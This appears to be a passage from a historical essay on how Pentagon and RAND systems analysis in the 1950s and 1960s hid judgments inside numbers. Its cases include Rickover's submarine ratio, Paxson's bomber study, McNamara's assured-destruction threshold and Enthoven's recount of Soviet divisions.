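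That exchange involved hardly any numbers. It depended on the choice of objective and a fact about air bases, and an officer could have followed every step without training in economics. White did use a number to defend the bomber. As Chief of Staff, he testified that the B-70 would be expensive but would cost the Russians about four times what it cost the United States, because they would have to defend against it. The magazine repeated the figure without saying how he had reached it. The United States had not yet bought the aircraft, and any such estimate had to put a price on defences the Soviet Union had not yet built against it.

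### Rickover and the figure of 1.41

Admiral Rickover offered a specific example of a misleading calculation. In an article that the U.S. Naval Institute published after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, he described a study by the Navy's own systems analysts in 1948. They had found that a nuclear submarine would be worth 1.41 times as much as a conventional one but would cost about twice as much, and had concluded that nuclear power was not worthwhile. The calculation is

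1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.7.

A dollar spent on nuclear submarines would buy about 70 per cent as much value as a dollar spent on conventional ones. A budget for ten conventional submarines, worth ten units, would pay for five nuclear ones, worth about seven.

Rickover's account leaves the origin of the figure 1.41 unclear. He did not give the original study's title, method or definition of a submarine's worth, and the study has not been traced. The number is close to the square root of two, so the analysts may have assumed that value rose with the square root of some quantity that nuclear power would double. It is also close to 24 divided by 17, so it could be a ratio of two scores. Both explanations are guesses, but no nuclear submarine existed in 1948, so at least the nuclear side of the comparison was a forecast, and giving the result to two decimal places implied more knowledge than anyone had.

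Dividing value by cost also assumes that the values of submarines can be added, so that two conventional ones, worth one unit each, beat a single nuclear one worth 1.41. Using the ratio involves an unstated choice about what submarines are for. Adding their values may be reasonable if the task is to watch as many harbours as possible, but not if it is to stay submerged for a month, because a second conventional submarine adds nothing when neither can do it.

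The conclusion would change only if a nuclear submarine was worth more than twice as much as a conventional one, about 40 per cent above the analysts' estimate. Later opinion in the Navy put its worth well above that. In the hearings published as *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1970*, Admiral Shifley told a congressman that the advantages were "so many fold higher" that a comparison was difficult. If "many fold" meant three, the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 0.7. But by then the Navy had operated nuclear submarines for years, experience the analysts of 1948 could not have had, and Shifley gave no number either. He promised to supply comparative costs, and the congressman suggested that he consult Rickover.

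Rickover presented the study as part of the Navy's opposition to nuclear power. According to a 1960 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, however, the Navy had followed nuclear fission since March 1939, fully appreciated what it could do for ships, and "made haste cautiously and deliberately". If so, the study may have been an honest attempt to decide how fast to go. Even if Rickover was right, the people misusing the ratio worked for the Navy, thirteen years before McNamara reached the Pentagon. Rickover's story supports the charge that a number can disguise a guess, but not Anderson's belief that decisions were safer with the professional military.

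### Rickover's own figures

In the same article Rickover made a numerical case for nuclear surface ships. A nuclear carrier raised the lifetime cost of its task group by 2 per cent, he wrote, and each of its four nuclear escorts raised it by another 1 per cent:

2 + (4 × 1) = 6 per cent.

The all-nuclear group cost 6% more than a conventional one and was "at least 50% more effective". On these figures, it was about 1.4 times as effective per dollar (1.5 ÷ 1.06).

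Rickover's reasons were mostly about fuel. Replacing a conventional carrier with a nuclear one doubled the group's range. Making two of the four escorts nuclear doubled it again, and making all four nuclear left it practically unlimited. The carrier and escorts burned two-thirds of a conventional group's fuel, so an all-nuclear group needed only the third that went to its aircraft. Rickover did not show how these advantages, though substantial, added up to 50 per cent. The gain would be far larger if effectiveness meant range, but it might be small if effectiveness meant the number of air strikes the group could fly near a friendly port with plenty of oil. The 50 per cent was his judgment of how much the advantages would matter in a future war.

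An earlier comparison reached a similar ratio in a different way. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970), Rickover quoted a House Armed Services Committee report which held that nuclear and conventional groups cost about the same over their lifetimes, partly because a conventional group needed six escorts to do the work of four nuclear ones. That is a ratio of 1.5, but Rickover did not say that his 50 per cent came from it, and the passage he quoted did not show how the ratio was derived. Charging the conventional group for two extra escorts and also crediting the nuclear group with 50 per cent more effectiveness would count some of the same advantage twice. Rickover's later figures avoided this by comparing groups with four escorts each.

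Rickover's conclusion may still have been right. If the extra cost was 6 per cent, a nuclear group needed to be only just over 6 per cent more effective to be the better buy, so his 50 per cent figure could have been badly wrong without changing the result. The cost figure matters more, and it depends on what he included. If nuclear propulsion adds $600 million to a group whose lifetime cost, including aircraft, is $10 billion, the increase is 6 per cent. If the ships alone cost $4 billion, the increase over that amount is 15 per cent. Rickover did not list what he had counted. Oil prices could also change the comparison. He quoted a House subcommittee's remark of December 1973 that higher oil prices had "made scrap paper out of past comparative cost estimates", and lower prices could have invalidated his.

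In his 1970 testimony, Rickover complained that in the analysts' work a hypothesis "turns immediately into a 'fact'", which then produces more non-facts like it, until everyone forgets that the whole enterprise is speculative. His own 50 per cent figure fits that description well, because he stated it without qualification as a property of nuclear task forces.

### Interested witnesses

Almost everyone in this dispute stood to gain from winning it. LeMay had built up Strategic Air Command, the bomber force. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that he clashed bitterly with Kennedy's and Johnson's officials and wanted nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union. Rickover was asking Congress to enlarge the programme he ran. Enthoven thought such interests shaped officers' judgment even when they were sincere. He said the admirals and generals in the bargaining commanded carriers and bombers,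 and nobody there represented a new weapon such as the Polaris submarine. Rickover made a similar criticism of admirals, accusing them of clinging to sail and then to coal.

Self-interest doesn't explain every objection. General Bernard Schriever, who set out the method's shortcomings in Air Force Magazine in 1968, had led the development of the Air Force's ballistic missiles, so he wasn't defending bombers against missiles. The analysts had interests too. Enthoven lamented that no powerful interest group favoured cost-effectiveness, but while McNamara was Secretary, Enthoven's own office gained authority whenever cost-effectiveness decided a question. Two decades later, Enthoven said he regretted nothing he had done.

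In 1970 Rickover accused Dr. Herrington, a senior official in the Systems Analysis office, of getting naval history wrong. Herrington had told the Naval War College that a force of 15 capital ships was close to an "eternal verity" of American planning. Rickover pointed out that the naval treaty that followed the Washington Conference of 1921 let the United States keep 18 battleships and have aircraft carriers as well, and that the Navy had only seven attack carriers in 1950. Rickover had an interest in the outcome, but that hardly matters because anyone can check these numbers. They show that one analyst was careless about history, though Herrington was right about the recent past, since by Rickover's own figures the approved number of attack carriers had stayed between 14 and 16 for the previous ten years.

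The wording of Rickover's complaint about hypotheses turning into facts closely follows a passage in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's 1969 essay on violence, so it cannot count as an independent report of what he had seen in the Pentagon. The complaint may be true, but showing that would require an example of a particular study in which it happened.

Testimony also carries more weight when it goes against the witness's interest. The Air Force had lost arguments because of cost-effectiveness studies, yet its magazine still called the method a good tool. Enthoven helped his critics by admitting that in 1961 he had advised McNamara not to demand every study done in the department, because he expected people to pressure the authors to "bias them and twist them". McNamara demanded the studies anyway and told Enthoven and others on his staff to keep them honest.

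## What former analysts said about their own methods

Enthoven worried that people would pressure analysts. James Schlesinger, an economist at RAND, thought that studies would be biased even without pressure. Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, told political scientists it was "almost tautological" that systems analysis would do good if people used it well. He asked what happened to it in a real government, where agencies control the data and have budgets to protect. His answer gives some support to every part of the charge that systems analysis disguised judgment as quantification, yet he ended by offering it "two and a half cheers".

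### How benefits drop out of the comparison

Analysts had inherited a preference for formal models, mathematical if possible, from operations research, and Schlesinger thought this led them to neglect variables that such models could not easily handle. An analyst can usually express costs in money, but can convert objectives into money only by making "rather arbitrary and subjective judgments". A cost-benefit study therefore tends to become "a crude cost comparison".

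Suppose the Army wants to be able to move a division overseas within 30 days, and can do it with ships for $400 million or aircraft for $500 million. Because both meet the requirement, the study treats their benefits as equal and compares only their costs. The aircraft, however, could also reach a country with no coast, and the ships could carry heavier equipment in a long war. Either advantage might matter more than the $100 million difference, but the analyst has defined the requirement so that neither counts. Schlesinger added that such studies gave too little attention to how well the preferred option would cope with unforeseen events.

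He expected errors of this kind to be small compared with what the government could gain from analysis, and he suspected that lavish spending on badly defined objectives did more harm overall. But he saw no reason for the two errors to cancel out in any particular study.

Better research might replace a guess about aircraft losses with a measurement, but Schlesinger did not expect it to remove judgment from the choice of criterion. He wrote that nobody had devised an adequate measure of merit for most higher-level problems, and that even an improved one would keep a substantial "irreducibly subjective element". His position was close to Wildavsky's, although Schlesinger wanted the government to do more analysis.

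Schlesinger also used the critics' own word when he warned that analysis "may help to disguise fundamental choice problems as efficiency problems". His example was the preservation of wilderness. Land planners usually looked for the best mixture of uses, trading a little of one for a little of another until no further trade brought a gain. A forest can supply slightly less timber and slightly more recreation, but it stops being a wilderness once a logging road runs through it. An analyst who looks for the best mixture has therefore decided against preservation before calculating anything.

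Schlesinger (1967), in *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies*, held that every major military study contained unstated political assumptions. He thought analysts could reasonably leave politics out to make part of a problem manageable, and that the main difficulties arose when officials moved from the study to a decision. One such assumption concerned the enemy's state of mind. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024), Schlesinger wrote in 1968 that strategy "depends on the image of the foe", and blamed American misjudgments of the Soviet Union on the image of a rational adversary with American values. An analyst can estimate how many Soviet cities a surviving missile force would destroy, but he cannot tell from that number whether the prospect would deter Soviet leaders.

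### Honest conviction

Schlesinger believed that officials often distorted analyses deliberately, but he thought the most damaging bias came from people who sincerely believed they were right. An analyst trusts some sources more than others, begins a study with existing views, and works for an organisation that tends to recruit people who think alike. Schlesinger thought that hiring more honest or more intelligent analysts would not help, because the problem was not caused by a lack of either quality.

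This makes disclosure harder than Hoag's rule about explicit steps suggests. An analyst can label an assumption only if he recognises it as one. If he is certain that bombers will get through, he will enter a high survival rate as a fact, and he probably won't rerun the calculation with a lower one. His reader cannot see the judgment, even though the analyst did not try to hide it.

Schlesinger said that reviewers tended to accept convenient conclusions and asked searching questions only about unwelcome ones. This can bias the results even when the analysts' errors are evenly balanced. Suppose ten studies contain one mistake each, and five of the mistakes favour a programme the reviewers like while the other five count against it. If the reviewers catch only the five that count against it, all the remaining mistakes favour the programme.

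Schlesinger admired how McNamara's team had handled the main strategic issues in 1961, but he thought the Pentagon had these tendencies too. He expected its leaders to be less critical of proposals they already liked and to defend programmes associated with them. His example was a rumour about the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. Before anyone signed a contract, someone had to judge that the necessary technology was "in hand", and the directorate supposedly applied this test more leniently when it wanted the contract. Schlesinger said he could not confirm the story, so it is evidence only of what a well-placed analyst found easy to believe.

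### The dam and the uranium plants

Schlesinger also observed that the agencies with the most questionable premises were often the most skilled with the new quantitative tools, and could use them to "beguile" the officials who reviewed their work. Both of his examples came from civilian programmes.

The Bureau of Reclamation, which built federal dams, wanted one at Marble Canyon on the Colorado River. It calculated the costs on the assumption that the power plant would have a load factor of 80 per cent, meaning that its average output would be 80 per cent of its maximum. After some criticism, the Bureau said that the dam would be used for "firming" power, to back up other supplies, and its estimate of the load factor fell to 50 per cent. Nobody insisted that it recalculate the costs. If nearly all the money goes on construction, and the plant's capacity stays the same, the cost of each unit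 of electricity rises by a factor of

0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6.

That is an increase of 60 per cent. The dam might still have been worth building, since backup power can sell for a higher price, but the original calculation no longer described the project. Congress had required cost-benefit calculations for water projects for years, and Schlesinger thought it was willing to be persuaded by them even when they were a formality.

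The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep three uranium enrichment plants running although the military no longer needed them. It argued that demand from power stations would strain its capacity around 1980, so it should enrich some of the uranium in advance. Schlesinger tested this with an interest rate of 5 per cent. A dollar invested for 15 years at that rate grows to

1.05¹⁵ ≈ $2.08.

Enriching uranium 15 years early therefore made sense only if enrichment would cost more than twice as much by the time the uranium was needed. Yet one of the main costs was electricity, which the Commission kept saying would get cheaper. Schlesinger's calculation needed only an interest rate and the Commission's forecast, so anyone who disputed the 5 per cent rate could substitute another. Even at 3 per cent, costs would have to rise by more than half.

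### Why Schlesinger still favoured analysis

The uranium case shows how Schlesinger hoped numbers would make an agency's claims easier to check. It is hard to argue with an agency that calls its plants vital to the nation's future, but once it has to say what they cost and what they will save, an outsider can check whether the answer makes sense. Schlesinger wrote that numbers move an argument "from the level of ideology or syllogism to the level of quantitative calculation". The public might still choose to pay for a wasteful programme, but its supporters would have to defend the expense, and he predicted that in the long run the government would waste less.

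He did not claim that this had happened yet, and he advised against assuming that the Commission would lose. The Marble Canyon case suggests that a calculation exposes a weak programme only when someone with influence wants to check it. Schlesinger told an old story about a farmer who turns down a technique for raising his output because he is already farming only half as well as he knows how. Officials often knew how to save money but would have offended an interest group by doing so. Schlesinger thought analysis could help in those cases mainly as a political instrument, by making the group's position harder to defend.

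Schlesinger's other main argument was that analysis "sharpens and educates the judgments and intuitions" of the people who decide. He believed it did this even when they used a study as camouflage for a decision they had already made. An official who has to justify a dam with numbers may at least discover what his case depends on. This is plausible, but Schlesinger offered no example of an official whose judgment had improved this way, and the same official might instead learn to write a more persuasive justification.

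### What RAND's analysts told one another

Doubts like Schlesinger's had circulated at RAND for more than a decade. In an internal working paper, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that systems analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used them changed.

Hitch was more hopeful in his 1955 lecture, but he conceded that the results so far left the case for analysing broad problems "comparatively unproved". RAND had struggled for eight years to choose criteria, with at best moderate success. Where decision-makers held different values, he thought the analyst should say which system suited each set of values. He admitted that a clever analysis could conceal a conflict over objectives as easily as a clever debate or essay.

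Hitch's main defence was that the difficulties were inherent in the problems. A general who relies on intuition also has to guess what the enemy will do, and he may not notice that he is guessing. Hitch gave an example of people drawing the wrong conclusion from experience. Air Force interceptors carried enough armament for an estimated 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber, which looked excellent by the standards of the Second World War. But almost all the money was spent on getting the interceptor within range, so it was foolish to economise on the weapons. More armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half and reduce the aircraft's performance by only about 5 per cent. Hitch acknowledged that some officers had probably worked this out without a formal study, but the Air Force had not changed its doctrine until it saw one.

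Two of his colleagues, Kahn and Mann (1957), gave the fullest advice on labelling judgments in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*. They distinguished an intuitive judgment, whose reasoning stays hidden, from a "considered opinion", whose reasoning the analyst sets out, and from a technical fact that others can check. They described a general who wants to drop more bombs in the next 30 days. His analyst finds that one tactic would double the number of bombs on target but triple the aircraft losses, while another would triple the bombs and multiply the losses by ten. If the air force would normally hit targets with 100 bombs and lose 10 aircraft, the first extra 100 bombs mean losing 20 more aircraft, and the next 100 mean losing another 70. The analyst stops there, and the general picks the second tactic because the bombs seem so important. Kahn and Mann point out that he could just as easily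 have said the opposite.

They thought an analyst should label any conclusion he could not support in this way as a conjecture. They also warned that a considered opinion could be "an extensive and misleading rationalization of a prejudged position", and that readers had little chance of detecting this when a mass of charts and calculations hid the reasoning. They noted that staff papers often opened with a list of assumptions, but that the list might omit the ones that influenced the results.

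Kahn and Mann's worked example shows how much a result can depend on one assumption. Two sides, Red and Blue, each divide a fixed military budget between attack and defence. Red strikes first and Blue retaliates. If Red must settle its budget first and Blue knows what Red has chosen, Blue can destroy about 65 per cent of Red's force. If Blue must choose first, it can destroy only about 50 per cent. The budgets and weapons are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about who knows what. Kahn and Mann pointed this out and said that such questions probably mattered much more than the mild approximations they had used to simplify the arithmetic.

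Edward Quade directed the RAND course where Kahn and Mann taught, and collected its lectures in *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964). He intended the book to show decision-makers the weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis as well as its strengths. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1966), he distinguished pitfalls inherent in the problem, such as how to treat things nobody can quantify, from those the analyst introduces, such as bias.

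The economist Thomas Schelling, another RAND veteran, doubted how far the government could extend such methods to diplomacy. In *PPBS and foreign affairs*, Schelling (1968) wrote that hard choices in foreign affairs must often rest on judgment instead of analysis. The United States dealt with more than a hundred countries, and the world changed so quickly that experience soon went out of date. Enthoven had used a similar point about experience to argue for analysis, but Schelling thought that only faith could support the hope of managing foreign policy above a minimum standard.

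Foreign aid is also hard to place in a budget organised by objective. Suppose the United States gives $20 million to a country that hosts one of its air bases. The grant may look extravagant if counted as aid for schools but cheap if counted as rent for the base, so whoever chooses its budget category largely decides how efficient it appears.

### Whether the warnings reached the people who used the results

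A defender of the analysts could argue that people who published so many warnings were not disguising anything. The warnings refute the claim that RAND taught its methods as a substitute for judgment. They also make a plot to deceive the Air Force unlikely, since Kahn and Mann said the main aim of the course was to make officers "better and more critical consumers" of systems analyses.

But an official who has heard a general warning about pitfalls still doesn't know which numbers in the study on his desk are guesses. A patient is in the same position if his doctor teaches students that X-rays can mislead but doesn't tell him that his own X-ray is blurred.

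Officers on the RAND course heard more of the warnings than most people, but even they missed some useful details. Kahn and Mann first wrote "Ten Common Pitfalls" as a diatribe against certain practices. For wider circulation they softened it and, to their regret, cut every classified or personal example. They explained elsewhere that real mistakes tended to stay classified. An officer could therefore learn that analysts often made a certain kind of error without learning which studies contained it. People could also miss even a plain caveat. Kahn and Mann insisted that the numbers in their example were hypothetical, and said they still bore "scars" from once failing to make this clear forcibly enough.

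Some of the Pentagon officials who used the results had been analysts themselves. They included Hitch, who ran the budget, and Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956, according to his interview for the LBJ Presidential Library. Both therefore knew the method's weaknesses well, and McNamara could ask them about any study he doubted. This is the best evidence that the warnings reached someone with power, but it does not show how often he asked or what they told him.

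Officials were more confident when addressing Congress, as in McNamara's phrase "reasonably precise calculation". As comptroller, Hitch testified that separating development from investment in the budget would let officials "plainly see" what it would cost to produce and deploy a weapon. Acquisition Talk's *First DoD Comptroller slams naive reformers who invented PPBS* (2022) reproduces the passage. Hitch did not contradict his 1955 lecture, since he was describing how to arrange the accounts and said that operating costs would be estimates. But the passage contains nothing like the lecture's warnings about uncertainty.

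President Johnson went much further when he extended PPBS to the civilian departments. The Spectator (1969) recalled his promise that "the full promise of a finer life can be brought to every American" at the lowest possible cost. The magazine reported that many officials felt he had oversold an idea the government had not fully tested. Schlesinger found Johnson's enthusiasm ironic, because the president was so skilled at announcing programmes before anyone had worked out what they would cost.

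Senators looked for the caveats themselves when Henry Jackson's subcommittee on national security held hearings on PPBS. Enthoven's testimony of 27 September and 18 October appears in *Planning, programming, budgeting* (Enthoven, 1967). Eric Lofgren, who writes the Acquisition Talk blog, later republished part of an exchange between Jackson and Enthoven. His verdict is in the title, *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (Lofgren, 2022). If he is right, producing more studies did not help, perhaps because a busy official with a dozen reports reads only the conclusions. The subcommittee also asked for a critic's view from inside the profession, which Schlesinger gave in *Planning, programming, budgeting, uses and abuses of analysis* (Schlesinger, 1968). By then McNamara's Pentagon had been using systems analysis for about seven years.

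Garry Brewer, also writing at RAND, thought the problem persisted into the next decade. His *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking* (1975) concluded that the people who used models, simulations and games did not know where the information in them came from, and had too little training to know what they were buying. He also blamed the experts for giving up responsibility and for neither knowing nor caring enough about their users. His complaint covers many kinds of model besides Enthoven's studies. Checking whether it applies to a particular Pentagon decision would require comparing the caveats in the full study with those in the summary that reached the Secretary.

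## Four defence studies and the judgments inside them

Brewer and most of the warnings from RAND described a general tendency. Four famous pieces of work show more exactly how a judgment got into a number and who was in a position to notice: RAND's comparison of bombers around 1950, the "assured destruction" standard for nuclear forces, the Pentagon's recount of Soviet divisions, and the statistics of progress in Vietnam.

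We cannot tell from four famous cases how often analysts disguised their judgments. People remember these studies because they were controversial, and much of the testimony comes from Enthoven, who took part in the later ones. To estimate the frequency, we would need a sample of ordinary studies, such as those on trucks and spare parts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. But a single case can show that a certain kind of concealment happened, or that analysis can expose a hidden judgment as well as hide one.

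### RAND's bomber comparison

The Air Force wanted to know what kind of bomber to buy for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson, the RAND mathematician usually credited with the name "systems analysis", led a team that compared a very large number of combinations of aircraft, bombs and ways of using them. The team looked for the combination that would do the most damage to Soviet targets for a fixed amount of money. The inputs included the price and performance of aircraft not yet built, and the share of bombers that Soviet defences would shoot down.

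The study favoured a large fleet of cheap, fairly slow turboprop bombers over a smaller fleet of fast jets. Soviet defences would destroy many of the slower aircraft, but enough would survive to carry out the attack. The comparison counted only monetary costs, so it included the price of a lost bomber but not the deaths of its crew.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. With $1 billion, an air force can buy 100 jets at $10 million each or 250 turboprops at $4 million each. Suppose that 80 per cent of the jets and 50 per cent of the turboprops get through and destroy one target each, and that the rest are lost with their crews of six. The turboprops destroy 125 targets, compared with 80 for the jets, but lose 750 airmen, compared with 120. With the turboprops, then, the air force destroys 45 more targets and 630 more airmen die, which is 14 deaths for each extra target.

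Now add a charge of *V* million dollars for every airman killed. On average a raid kills 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 airmen per jet and 0.5 × 6 = 3 per turboprop, so the number of targets destroyed per million dollars is

jets: 0.8 ÷ (10 + 1.2*V*)

turboprops: 0.5 ÷ (4 + 3*V*).

These are equal when *V* is 1. The turboprop is the better buy if an airman's life is valued at less than $1 million, and the jet is better if it is valued at more. Leaving the crews out of the analysis amounts to setting *V* at zero, while a general who would never send men on such terms has set it above 1.

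The Air Force rejected Paxson's study. The usual account gives two reasons. Many Air Force leaders had flown bombers and would not accept a comparison that gave no weight to crew deaths. They also wanted a fast jet, and Paxson had recommended a propeller plane. It is hard to know how much the first reason mattered, since the Air Force later wanted the B-70 largely because it flew higher and faster. But the objection about the crews was sound, whatever the leaders' motives.

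RAND's analysts came to discuss the problem of narrow criteria openly. The outline of RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* lists "maximizing a specific performance parameter" as too narrow a goal, other goals as "broad but empty", and intermediate criteria as useful but not final. It also mentions *a fortiori* comparisons, in which the analyst resolves every doubt in favour of the rival option and shows that it still loses. If the turboprop had remained the better buy with each airman valued at $20 million, hardly anyone could have objected on behalf of the crews, but in the invented case it stops being the better buy when each airman is valued at $1 million.

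Officers at Air Force headquarters could see what the study had left out because they knew what losing a bomber meant, but few other people could. RAND recalled in essays for its anniversary that its founders wanted access to the Air Force at all levels and the greatest possible freedom to choose what to study. Enthoven told American Heritage that confidentiality was one of the conditions of that freedom. RAND's analysts did not talk to the press, the Army or the Navy, and their thinking did not circulate widely even inside the Air Force, so a bomber crew in 1950 would have had no way to learn that a study had given their deaths no weight.

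The episode counts against the claim of borrowed authority, at least for this audience. Air Force officers understood the subject well enough to reject a study that their service had paid for.

### Assured destruction

McNamara had to decide how many nuclear missiles and bombers were enough. His criterion, assured destruction, required the United States to be able to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy a certain share of the Soviet population and industry. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2020) trace his part in creating the concept, which the Pentagon used to size its strategic forces.

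By 1968 McNamara had set the shares at 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industrial capacity. His staff estimated how much damage different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do. Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith repeated the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), their book about the McNamara years.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
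|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | nearly 30% | 76% |

The first column counts the warheads that explode on their targets. The United States would have to own more than that. If 60 per cent of its missiles survived the first strike, 80 per cent of the survivors worked and 90 per cent of those got through the defences, then delivering 200 warheads would require

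200 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 463.

These percentages are invented, but the real ones were forecasts too. If only 40 per cent of the missiles survived, the requirement would rise to nearly 700.

In his American Heritage interview, Enthoven called the reasoning behind such tables a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. A graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent rises steeply and then levels off, because the first warheads go to the most valuable targets and the later ones have little left to hit. The table shows this pattern for industry. The first 100 warheads destroy 59 per cent of it, the second 100 add 13 percentage points, and the next 200 add only 4. Deaths level off much less clearly, so someone who looked only at deaths would see no obvious place to stop adding warheads. The second 100 warheads kill about 15 million people, and the next 200 kill about 22 million, or 11 million per hundred.

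McNamara needed to know how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. He could not have read that from the curve, even if it had been perfectly flat, because it showed only how little extra damage the extra money would buy. The answer depended on what Schlesinger called "the image of the foe". If the prospect of losing one city would deter Soviet leaders, 100 warheads would be far too many, but 400 might not be enough if they were convinced that an American attack was coming anyway.

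The threshold largely determined how many warheads the Pentagon thought it needed. One hundred warheads already destroy more than half of Soviet industry, so the requirement depends on the population threshold. A threshold of 15 per cent requires 100 warheads, and a threshold of 30 per cent requires about 400. Within McNamara's own range, linear interpolation between the rows of the table gives about 180 warheads for 20 per cent and about 290 for 25 per cent.

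McNamara also lowered the threshold. In early 1965 he told Congress that the United States should be able to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of its industry. By January 1968 he had reduced this to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry, though he had not learned in the meantime that Soviet leaders were easier to deter.

Enthoven and Smith called the threshold a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the President and Congress had accepted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book adds that the figures were public and debated at the time, since McNamara used them in his annual statements to Congress. In January 1968 he introduced the threshold with the words "I would judge", so a senator who read the statement could see that it was his opinion and could have challenged it. Congress did not dispute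 the threshold, according to a passage of the book quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Enthoven was just as cautious about other predictions of Soviet behaviour. Speaking of the missile-defence dispute, he said he did not think anyone could put a "meaningful numerical probability" on how the Soviet Union would react (Enthoven, 1968).

Brookings (2012) published a harsher view of assured destruction, arguing that the method seemed to answer the question of how much was enough "with apparent mathematical precision" and that an entire generation of officials and commentators had learned to think this way. Both accounts may be true. McNamara's staff estimated deaths and damage to the nearest percentage point, while McNamara picked the threshold in round numbers. People who saw the two together every year could easily have forgotten that only the estimates were calculated, and so given the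 threshold an authority McNamara had not claimed.

Calculating the damage also required judgments, and these were harder to see. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) argued in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* that McNamara's curve put deaths well below what could occur. The calculations appeared to leave out radioactive fallout and the effects of economic collapse on survivors. They estimated that about 50 equivalent megatons could destroy half of the Soviet Union's urban area by blast and fire. (Equivalent megatons adjust for the fact that several small warheads destroy a larger area than one big warhead with the same total yield.) If so, McNamara could have met his threshold with far fewer than 200 warheads. They wanted both countries to cut their arsenals by nine-tenths, so a low estimate of the force needed suited them, but leaving out fallout would understate deaths whatever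 one thinks of disarmament.

Estimates of this kind are sensitive to details that few readers would think to ask about. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces figures in which a Soviet attack on American missile silos, with two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, kills 1 per cent of the US population if both explode in the air and 3 per cent if one explodes on the ground, which produces far more fallout. With three-megaton warheads, the estimates reach 8 to 10 per cent.

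McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought the threshold was unreal. In a passage that Feiveson and colleagues quote, he wrote that political leaders would recognise a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder". McNamara had met arguments for a smaller force before, and had rejected "minimum deterrence" based on submarine missiles in a memorandum to Kennedy. Bundy had some basis for his opinion, having watched two American presidents closely, but like McNamara he was guessing about Soviet leaders. Inference cites interviews from after the Cold War which revealed that the Soviet Union had never considered mutual assured destruction a condition it should accept. American threats may still have deterred it, but Soviet planners did not think about the problem in the terms McNamara assumed in his table.

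The criterion also involved a value choice. Paxson's comparison had given dead airmen no weight, but assured destruction counted dead civilians as a benefit, because the money was spent on the ability to kill them. Donald Brennan, the strategist who popularised the acronym MAD for mutual assured destruction, objected to this. *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying that "we should not deliberately create a system" whose failure would exterminate millions of innocent people. Brennan did not have to uncover the choice, because McNamara had stated it as openly as he had stated the threshold.

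Assured destruction affected budgets more than war plans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara never changed the war plan to match it, but it became a rallying point for people who wanted to limit American strategic forces. That may have been its main use, since the services kept asking for more missiles and McNamara needed a reason to stop somewhere. Like Rickover's figure of 1.41 for the worth of a nuclear submarine, the threshold was a judgment in numerical form, but everyone knew the judgment was McNamara's.

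### Counting Soviet divisions

In the defenders' best case, the misleading number came from the military. During the 1950s NATO's planners usually concluded that they could not resist a Soviet invasion of Western Europe without using nuclear weapons. They measured strength in divisions, of which the Soviet Union supposedly had about 175 and the United States had 16.

Enthoven explained to WGBH why this made no sense to him. The Soviet army had about two million men and the American army about one million. Dividing each army by its number of divisions gives

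Soviet Union: 2,000,000 ÷ 175 ≈ 11,400 men per division

United States: 1,000,000 ÷ 16 = 62,500 men per division.

These totals include everyone in the army, from riflemen to instructors and clerks. If the Soviet army had formed divisions at the American rate, it would have had 32. The Soviet advantage was 11 to 1 in divisions but only 2 to 1 in men. Either the Soviet Union could run a division with less than a fifth of the people the United States used, or a Soviet division was a different kind of unit from an American one.

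Enthoven's analysts found that a Soviet division was much smaller than an American one. The US Army said it needed 30,000 men in peacetime and 45,000 in wartime to keep one division in Europe, including the artillery, engineers and other support around it. The corresponding Soviet forces were considerably less than half as large. Yet planners' charts counted one Soviet division as equal to one American division, an assumption nobody had to defend because it did not have to be stated.

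The office could check the assumption because the same people studied both sides. The US Air Force might tell them that a pilot had to fly 25 hours a month to be ready for war, and they would then find in the intelligence that Soviet pilots flew very little. A planner who only counted aircraft would have missed the difference. Barrett's *Too Little McNamara?*, a Time review of Enthoven and Smith's book, adds that the aircraft counts had originally included only aircraft officially assigned to combat units and left out large reinforcements that were readily available.

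Enthoven's staff began counting men, guns and tanks instead of divisions. He said NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in the central region of Europe. Worldwide, NATO had about as many military personnel as the Pact, or perhaps a few more.

The recount needed little technique. General Maxwell Taylor had already asked in his book *The Uncertain Trumpet* how a country whose population was not much larger than that of the United States could have such a vast army. Paul Nitze and William Kaufmann had also publicly doubted the Soviet advantage. Enthoven's office added access to the intelligence data and the time to go through it, and could ask the agencies to collect more.

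Counting men also required judgments. It treats one soldier as equal to another, regardless of how well armed he is or how quickly he can reach the front. An army with many fighting units and little support might do well in a short war and collapse in a long one, so the right count depends partly on how long the war lasts. NATO's governments disagreed about how long that would be. Enthoven recalled that Britain did not want to give its army in Germany more than about three days' ammunition. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, said the war would be over in three days, and Enthoven replied that it would be if the army had only three days' ammunition.

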